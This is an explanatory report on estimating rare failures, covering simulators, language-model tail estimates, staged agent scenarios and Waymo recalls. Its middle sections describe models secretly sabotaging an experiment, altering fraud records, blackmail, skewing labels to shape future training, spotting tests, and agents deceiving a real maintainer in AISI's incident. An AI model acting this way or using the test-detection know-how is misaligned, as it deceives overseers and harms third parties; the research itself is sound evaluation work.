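Like a simulator search, splitting needs a score for how close a safe run came to failing. Suppose a car stops well short of every pedestrian it detects, but doesn't detect people in wheelchairs. If the first N runs include no wheelchair, the tenth that came closest to failing will be runs in which someone on foot stepped out late. The later stages will then concentrate on people stepping out even later, and the estimate will probably leave out the wheelchair failures.

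Some failures of language models do have a natural score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies replies that are far too long, scored by length, and replies that keep repeating themselves, scored by repetition. The method only requires sending prompts and reading the replies, so it works on commercial models, and the paper applies it to two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It can estimate the probability that a model's reply exceeds a chosen length with as few as 200 queries.

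These probabilities depend on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by turning random numbers into tokens from a second model's vocabulary, so the prompts probably look little like what people type. The estimates changed substantially when the team used a different second model, so they present the estimates as a way to compare models on the same prompts and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

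### Learning from weaker agents

Splitting needs intermediate stages, which a policy that simply fails or succeeds does not provide. Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing from a random starting posture. The median of five trained agents fell once in 110,000 episodes. Training had lasted about 300,000 episodes, so a test of the same length would have produced only two or three falls.

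Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. The researchers trained a network on data from these versions to predict f(x), the probability of falling from posture x. To choose postures for testing the final agent, they drew from P and kept each posture with probability √f(x), so Q(x) was proportional to P(x)√f(x).

The square root is there because a fall from a given posture is partly a matter of chance. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of P(x)² f(x)/Q(x), and this choice of Q minimizes that sum. A posture with a 1% chance of a fall therefore gets ten times as many runs as an equally common one with a 0.01% chance, although a fall from it is a hundred times as likely.

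They ran the same test on agents that drive a simulated racing car, where a failure is hitting a wall.

| Task | Episodes with plain sampling | Episodes with the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

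Estimates counted as good enough if they were within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For the humanoid, the predictor's saving was about 90 times larger for finding a failure than for estimating the rate. This makes sense because a search can stop at the easiest posture to fall from, whereas an estimate has to cover all the others too. The researchers knew the true rates from 5 million plain runs in driving and 20 million with the humanoid, so meeting this standard is good evidence that the predictor hadn't missed a large group of failures.

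The estimates also helped the researchers choose between agents. When they tested 50 versions of the humanoid with plain sampling, 36 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. With the predictor, the researchers could pick a version that fell less than a third as often as the one they would have chosen using plain sampling.

The method relies on weak and strong versions of a policy failing in related ways. That is plausible for a humanoid losing its balance, but less so for failures that take skill. The Tartu driving policy avoided a red-light penalty by driving round the end of the stop line, and its early versions may not have steered well enough to do that. A predictor trained on the early versions' crashes would not have learned to select red-light scenarios for testing the final policy.

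Human drivers can take the place of the weaker agents. Researchers who test automated vehicles, including Shuo Feng and colleagues in 2023, use importance sampling to make dangerous encounters more common in simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) sets out how one such test works. At each moment, the test gives every manoeuvre that a nearby car could make a criticality:

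criticality = how often drivers make the manoeuvre × the chance that it leads to a crash.

A manoeuvre's criticality is how often drivers make it multiplied by how often it causes a crash. A cut-in that drivers make once in 10,000 opportunities and that causes a crash 1% of the time is therefore as critical as a sudden stop that they make once in 100 opportunities and that causes a crash once in 10,000 times. The test makes critical manoeuvres more common for one nearby car, lets the others drive normally, and uses the weights to correct the crash count for the added manoeuvres.

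The test uses a model of human driving to estimate the chance of a crash, because nobody yet knows that chance for the vehicle under test. If the vehicle makes mistakes that people rarely make, such as trying to pass police cars that are holding back traffic, the test will assign those situations a low criticality and seldom include them. The average over many tests would still be right for the simulated traffic, but a single test could easily give too low a crash rate, as in the example with the second region.

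### Rare outputs of language models

Whether a language model fails depends partly on chance, both in which prompt it receives and in which reply it gives. A chatbot usually draws each token at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three very small models. They drew prompts from simple distributions, such as random English words, and measured how often a model ranked a particular token as the most likely next one. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to find the true frequencies, and picked tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens ranked first even once.

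Their importance-sampling methods favour prompts that raise the target token's score. A different approach, which they call activation extrapolation, doesn't need a prompt that produces the token. Suppose the token appears only when two parts of the network's internal activity are both unusually high, and each is high in one prompt in 10,000. In 65,536 prompts, a tester would see each part high about six or seven times but probably never both at once. If the parts are independent, the tester can multiply the two frequencies to estimate that the token appears in one prompt in 100 million.

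The weak point is the assumption of independence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give an example from arithmetic. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we should expect both to hold for more than 5,000 values of x below a million. They both hold only for x = 2, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

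In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. They remain interested in extrapolation because it can work where a search can't. For example, no one can find an input to a good cryptographic hash function that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how rare that output is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses their extrapolation method as a baseline for an approach that samples the network's internal activity.

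Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the chance that a model gives a harmful reply when its replies are sampled at random. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

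To estimate such probabilities with fewer replies, the team created an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, then gave each harmful reply the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model.

The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can, or the estimate will leave some out. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

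Much smaller estimates are hard to check. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 replies without a harmful one show only that the probability is below three in 10,000. The check also relies on a second model to classify replies as harmful or harmless. If that model wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, these errors alone will produce an apparent failure rate of one in 10,000.

Long replies make the weights unstable, because the weight of a reply is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control this instability during training. They change the original model's parameters to make the rare event more common, and apply a penalty for moving away from the original that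 gets stronger when a few replies begin to dominate the estimate. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs needs no examples of the event.

Yang and colleagues tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. After training, estimates based on 128 replies from the small model GPT-2 had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. An event with a true probability of one in 100 million might therefore get an estimate anywhere from about 1 in 1.6 billion to 1 in 6 million. This is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. However, the larger of their two models has only about 2.6 billion parameters.

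### From a thousand prompts to a deployment

A deployed model receives far more prompts than any test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test set by looking at its riskiest prompts. They call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Let q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

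−log q(n) = C n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value, when n grows tenfold. It should shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then 1.78. One prompt in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above 1.7%, although no prompt in the test came near these values.

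Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. In tests about instructions for making dangerous substances, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. About a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

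Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller test on whole replies had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The largest deployment in the experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in deployment would mean extrapolating a thousand times further, and nobody has checked whether the curve keeps its shape at that scale.

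If the curve holds, much of a model's risk may come from a small share of its prompts. This would help a tester who could describe those prompts, but Angell and colleagues found that describing them can be difficult. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. For the riskiest rewording, which asked for "strategies" to do this "on account of" gender, it was 1.4 × 10⁻³, 10,000 times as high. A description by topic would cover both versions, and no obvious description would separate them.

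### When the deployment distribution changes

All of these estimates depend on P, the distribution of situations that arise in use. P determines the weights in importance sampling, the first set of runs in splitting, and the prompts in a forecast. If P is wrong, extra runs make the tester more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it.

Errors in P matter most in the tails. Suppose a car crashes whenever a van hides a pedestrian for longer than a certain time. If the tester models the hiding time as a normal distribution, and the crash threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the average, the estimated crash rate is one in a million. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than in the model, the real rate is nearly eight in a million. An estimate of the crash rate with a standard error of 10% could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly eight.

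P also changes after the test, as people find new uses for a system or companies introduce it in new places. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use and updating the forecast during deployment. Reporting P(A) and f(A) separately for each known failure region also lets a tester who learns that a region has become more common update the estimate without testing the policy again.

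An adversary changes P deliberately, and Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to worry about very rare failures. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the model, but acknowledge that real attackers may. An attacker who knew f(x) would ignore P and keep trying the situation where f(x) is highest. Uesato and colleagues show that this is also the quickest way for a tester to find one failure.

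An attacker who kept sending Llama-3.1-8B the original question about gender would need about 21 million attempts for a 95% chance of a harmful reply, if the estimate is right. With the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, the attacker would need about 2,100.

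## Staged scenarios for language-model agents

Methods for estimating rare outputs of language models mostly deal with one reply to one prompt. An agent that reads email, edits files and runs commands can also fail over many steps, and some of its failures occur only in particular situations, such as when a user is covering up a fraud. Logs of ordinary use contain few such situations, so evaluators write them. The evaluators or another model usually make up all the text the agent sees, including its colleagues' emails and the results of its commands.

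A staged scenario measures how often the agent fails in a situation A, written f(A), but not how often A comes up in use, P(A). Much of the dispute over these tests is about how useful f(A) is without P(A).

### Writing, running and grading a scenario

Staging a scenario takes five steps:

1. Define the behaviour of interest precisely enough that two people who read a transcript would agree on whether it happened.
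2. Write a setting that gives the agent a motive for the behaviour and an opportunity.
3. Run the scenario many times, because a language model's replies vary from run to run.
4. Grade the transcripts, usually with another language model as the judge.
5. Change one element of the setting and run it again, to see what the behaviour depends on.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested whether agents would secretly sabotage a research project at an AI company. In their scenario, an agent working on the project has objected to an experiment on a model out of concern for that model's welfare, and the project lead has overruled it. The agent therefore has a motive for sabotage, and it has the opportunity because it is allowed to edit the project's code. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had GPT-5.5 sort the transcripts.

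Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. The other 11 models interfered secretly in one of 220 runs. Many of them did stop or change the experiment without permission and tell the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

Twenty runs give only a rough rate. The 95% confidence interval for 11 in 20 is about 34% to 74%, and by the 3/n rule, a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still do so up to 15% of the time. The researchers had also revised the scenario by testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody has looked for the version in which it would fail. Similarly, the strongest attackers against one simulated robot were often not the strongest against the next.

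In a second scenario, the user has the motive to deceive. A founder closing down a company asks the agent to tidy up records in a way that would hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed by acting against the founder instead. In one run, it secretly warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse here, so altering the records and warning the investors are both failures, but a judge that looked only for altered records would miss the warning.

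Changing one element of a scenario can show what causes a behaviour. In another experiment by Lynch and colleagues, a model had to label transcripts in which a second model refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt did not say what developers would do with the transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 27.8% of calls. The rate rose to 85.6% when the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage such behaviour in future models, and fell to 16.7% when it said this about transcripts labelled compliant instead. The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

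GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of calls when the prompt threatened the refusals. But the researchers chose transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance because Claude models often treat those subjects as morally important, so other subjects might affect other companies' models more.

### When one model tests another

Writing a convincing scenario by hand takes a lot of work, and Anthropic's tool *Petri* (2025) automates most of it. A researcher describes the scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays every role except that of the model under test, writing the instructions, the user's messages and the output of any commands. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.

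Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenario descriptions. The models' failures included deceiving users and undermining oversight. Anthropic has since used the tool in assessing every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Petri also makes it easy to vary a scenario. Anthropic placed models as agents in fictional organisations, gave them routine tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Models were much more likely to report the organisation to outsiders when they worked autonomously rather than answering to a user, and when its leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. Ominous remarks, such as that a regulator must not find out, measurably changed the behaviour of only two models.

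Anthropic then removed the wrongdoing from the scenario. In one version, the company released clean water into the ocean, and its documents described this as safe but included a request that staff keep it quiet. Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often. Their behaviour apparently depends partly on how much the situation resembles a story about a scandal. A tester who had run only the version with real wrongdoing might have attributed the reporting to moral judgement alone.

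Petri's scores depend on which scenarios somebody chose to include, so they don't measure how often a behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour. A model reads the definition of the behaviour, writes perhaps 100 different scenarios that might bring it out, and runs them with the model under test. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

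To check that Bloom's measurements are valid, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits, such as flattery or getting steadily more cheerful during a conversation. They hid these instructions from the judge and compared each model with an uninstructed copy. Bloom clearly distinguished the two for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed copy showed about as often. This is a fairly easy test, because a trait written into a model's instructions is probably easier to detect than a natural one that appears once in a thousand conversations.

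The research lab Transluce trains "investigator agents" to find prompts that make another model behave in a chosen way. This resembles training a Go adversary more than Petri does, because Petri's auditor follows written instructions and doesn't learn from one audit to the next.

The auditors and judges also make mistakes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor in Petri, it mistook itself for the model under test in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. The choice of model for these roles can also change a result. In Bloom's scenarios for the growing-cheerfulness trait, the instructed and uninstructed models differed by about one point when GPT-5 played out the scenarios and by about six points when other models did.

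Gupta and colleagues compared judges with human graders on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the humans, where 1 means that both put the transcripts in the same order. In Petri, a judge that scored the same transcript twice typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85 with itself. Such judges are good enough for picking out transcripts that a person should read, but their scores are weak evidence that one model misbehaves slightly less than another.

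Some judging errors are systematic. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, though it mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. The labelling experiment suggests that a judge's verdict may also depend on how it predicts developers will use that verdict. Lynch and colleagues saw the same pattern in Petri's auditor when they asked it to label its own audits.

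### Are the scenarios too contrived?

The best-known staged failure comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of models from several companies. A model facing shutdown read company emails showing that an employee was having an affair, and in some runs it used the affair to blackmail the employee.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argue that the blackmail scenario shows little about how models would behave in real use. They point out that the study's researchers acknowledge in the supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Nobody knows whether the model would have done the same in a less contrived situation.

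Summerfield and colleagues compare such studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The researchers got excited about anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues think that an evaluator who writes a scenario around one tempting misdeed may be doing something similar.

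Summerfield and colleagues also ask for better controls. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A, then learns that dessert B is better, and wavers between the two. No one would find this alarming. They argue that a model told to finish a task at all costs, and then to shut down, faces the same kind of conflict in a more frightening story. Evaluators could run both versions. If the model wavers equally often in both, its poor handling of conflicting instructions explains the shutdown result, and there is no need to suppose that it wants to survive. Continuing to run after being told to shut down would still be a failure, even if the cause was confusion.

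Defenders of staged tests reply that a failure in a contrived situation shows a disposition that a rare real situation could trigger. Lynch and colleagues call their results early warning signs and mention a case that happened outside a test. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

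A staged test measures how often a model fails in the scenario. The number of failures in deployment also depends on how many tasks agents carry out and how many of them resemble the scenario, and nobody has those numbers. In an invented example, agents carry out 100 million tasks a week, and the model fails in half of those that resemble the scenario. It would fail about five times a week if one task in ten million resembled the scenario, but only about once in four years if one in ten billion did.

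An agent's failure rate may be much higher in a staged scenario than in similar real cases if the scenario closes off options the agent would usually have, such as objecting, asking someone or doing nothing. Evaluators can check this by restoring those options. In the labelling experiment, Lynch and colleagues added a third label that let the model decline to answer. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 4.4%, which supports the critics. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls, so the lack of an alternative can't explain all of its errors.

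Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model that does harm only when instructed is still a risk, but they consider the risk much smaller because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring only if the people giving the instructions mean well. The founder in the fraud scenario did not mean well, and his request was far less contrived than the blackmail story.

Anthropic has reported large reductions in misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests. This is encouraging, but a low failure rate on a published scenario is weak evidence about new scenarios. KataGo, for example, learned to beat the original ring attack and then lost to attacks that used new rings.

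### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If it makes the model behave better, the measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of evaluation runs, and fails in 2% of those runs and 20% of the rest. The evaluators will measure a failure rate of 5.6%, but in real use, where the model suspects nothing, the rate will be 20%.

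The measured rate can also be too high. A model that takes the scenario for fiction may play the villain because the story seems to call for one.

The usual measure is how often a model writes, typically in its reasoning, that it may be in a test. The rates vary widely:

| Model | Situation | Runs or replies in which the model voiced suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic's tests of the model's internal activity | 80% |
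| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Sabotage scenario | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | Sabotage scenario | 25% (5 of 20) |
| Ten models from other companies (2026) | Sabotage scenario | 0% to 10% each |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Real harmful requests from users | About 1% |

The last row shows that models sometimes mistake real requests for tests. The first row comes from the Longterm Wiki, which summarises other people's research. According to the wiki, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong.

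In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion most often and was also the model that kept sabotaging the experiment in secret. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). With so few runs, that difference is too small to show whether suspicion had any effect.

An intervention on Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence. The Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity related to fake or suspicious content. The share of runs in which the model voiced suspicion fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the pattern, and the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that awareness of the staging had been hiding some failures. But a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might also be worse at noticing harmful requests, which would itself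 raise the rate of misbehaviour.

A model can recognise a test without saying so, and *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that voiced suspicion therefore gives only a lower bound on awareness. Another way to measure awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Models do better than chance at this, but Summerfield and colleagues warn against concluding that they know when they are being tested themselves. Similarly, a network can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to detect whether its own computer is indoors.

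### Making tests look like real use

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue that can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Some are in the environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool whose outputs contradict each other. Petri's original auditor produced many clues of this kind. It used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do when writing to chatbots, and some of its scenarios were dated before the tested model's training ended. Other clues are part of the task, such as giving an agent unusual authority and access to secrets. Evaluators can remove the first kind, but removing the second may leave nothing to test.

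Anthropic added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible, and rewrote the scenario descriptions by hand. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. For example, a drop of that size would take a model from voicing suspicion in 20% of runs to about 10.5%.

Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the more realistic tests. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers thought the likely reason was that some models had missed the opportunities for misbehaviour, which now came later and among more routine material. A model may therefore have a low failure rate in a realistic test only because it overlooked these opportunities, and it might still misbehave if it noticed one.

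Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They measured realism by showing a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong, so 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the two apart. On coding tasks designed to tempt a model to cheat, the real material raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

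Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. Awareness of being tested may have had little effect on it. A model may also change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it isn't in a test, and these transcripts were still far from convincing enough for that.

In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even when the auditor had the real material. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. It was mostly the task that revealed the scenario was staged. This is a problem for evaluators, because the most worrying scenarios are often the least like everyday work.

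*Measuring eval awareness* (Menon) found two problems with this measure. Judges rate a transcript as more realistic when they see it second, and win rates suggest much more realism than the same judges' scores for single transcripts. The inflation was 4 to 7 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge and 28 to 45 points with Sonnet 4.5. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 as their main judge, so 32.8% is probably too high as an absolute figure. The improvement over 4.6% is more credible, because the same judge measured both.

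AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Evaluators can also use real conversations instead of simulated ones. Kissane and colleagues took the first messages of harmful conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had newer models answer them. These are the real requests in the last row of the table. OpenAI's production evaluations also use real conversations, and the Longterm Wiki reports that models express far less awareness of being tested in them than in staged tests.

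Another advantage of real conversations is that evaluators can draw them at random from current use. This makes the test a representative sample, though such a sample contains few rare situations. Recorded conversations are also hard to use for agents. If a new model runs a command that the old one didn't, the recording contains no result for it, just as a replayed car can't brake for the car under test.

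### AISI's 122 runs with live internet access

In July 2026, a test at AISI affected real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, which compared two simulated computer networks on which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI ran seven models, 122 times in total. The agents also had access to the live internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

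AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations across ten of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
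|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. The usual confidence interval formulas would therefore overstate the precision of the 21%.

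AISI tested these models with altered safeguards, in configurations the public can't get, so neither 21% nor the overall 8% is an estimate for ordinary use. The developers' filters might have blocked some of the actions, and ordinary users rarely ask an agent to break into a network. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere and that there is no clear indication of it outside testing.

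The filters and the internet access probably had different effects, though. A filter blocks certain activity but doesn't necessarily change what an agent will try. With the filters on, the same agent might have made some of the same attempts and failed earlier. Internet access was less unusual, since many ordinary agents have it, but it mattered here because it let the agents reach people who had nothing to do with the test.

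These runs are also harder to dismiss as contrived than the blackmail scenario. No one had written a story in which deceiving a stranger was the obvious next step, and AISI hadn't expected the deception. But AISI can't be sure when the agents treated their surroundings as real and when they treated them as part of a fictional test. That makes the agents' motive harder to interpret, but a person who receives a deceptive message is no safer if the agent believes that person is part of an exercise.

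Tasks that seem impossible within the rules may be a failure region that testers can describe in advance. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions contributed to the failure by leading the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Summerfield and colleagues mention a study in which models playing against a strong chess program occasionally altered the board, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. Each of Kissane and colleagues' coding tasks likewise included a test that no correct program could pass.

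In some of AISI's runs, the agent broke the rules even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so an impossible task isn't the whole explanation. But impossible tasks can arise without a villain or a secret affair, since people at work regularly give agents a wrong password, a broken test or instructions that can't all be followed. P(A) is therefore unlikely to be tiny. Developers could estimate it by counting such tasks in their logs, then stage the common ones to measure f(A).

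## Failures recorded in deployed robotaxis

Waymo, an Alphabet company, carries passengers in robotaxis through ordinary traffic every day, so researchers can study the robotaxis' failures without staging them. Waymo also reports safety defects to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in recall reports that give dates, incidents and remedies.

When Waymo recalls its robotaxis, it sends them new software or limits where and when they drive, without bringing them back to a garage. A recall covers every car that runs the affected software, however few of them failed.

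| Recall | Vehicles | Events reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded higher-speed roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | 13 | New software, 16–29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway trips, with a final remedy to follow |
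| Police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | 1 collision | New software, finished 6 November |

The first three rows come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, Part 573 Safety Recall Reports 25E084 (2025), 26E026 (2026) and 26E035 (2026). The November figures come from two press accounts, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

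### Noticing the hazard and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Flooding is a rare situation that arises naturally. The filing describes only this event, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

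The behaviour behind Waymo's school bus recall appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Stopped school buses are common, and they were as common after the release as before. Only the policy had changed, so this case isn't clearly shifted, rare or contrived. Rerunning old scenes with stopped school buses on the new release might have revealed the problem.

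The hand-signal recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to, but cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal crash report, probably describes the same event. It records a Waymo travelling at 8 mph in Austin, property damage and no reported injuries, but doesn't give the day.

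This situation is rare, since few trips pass an officer directing traffic and the car loses sight of the officer on even fewer. The officer arranged it, but not to make the car fail, so it isn't contrived the way putting a cone on a robotaxi's bonnet is.

In all three cases the car detected the hazard and began to respond correctly, then drove on. A test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would have recorded a success. An alarm for unfamiliar observations might not have helped either, because the car had identified the hazard.

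In the school-bus case, one rule required the car to wait for the bus and another required it not to block the bus, and the car gave priority to the wrong one. Waymo gave a similar explanation for some of the freeway incidents, in which the car put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Testers who know a system's rules can look for more failures of this kind by listing the situations in which two rules require different actions. Thirty rules make 435 pairs, which is few enough to check.

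### Roadworks, traffic breaks and a power cut

The June recall covers incidents on three dates. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed and entered planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May.

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls construction zones a daily feature of American freeways. Robotaxis therefore meet them often, and if Waymo's training covered them poorly, this is a case of distribution shift. Poor coverage seems likely, because Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025. But if the training did cover them and the car still prioritized the hazards wrongly, adding more recordings of roadworks wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

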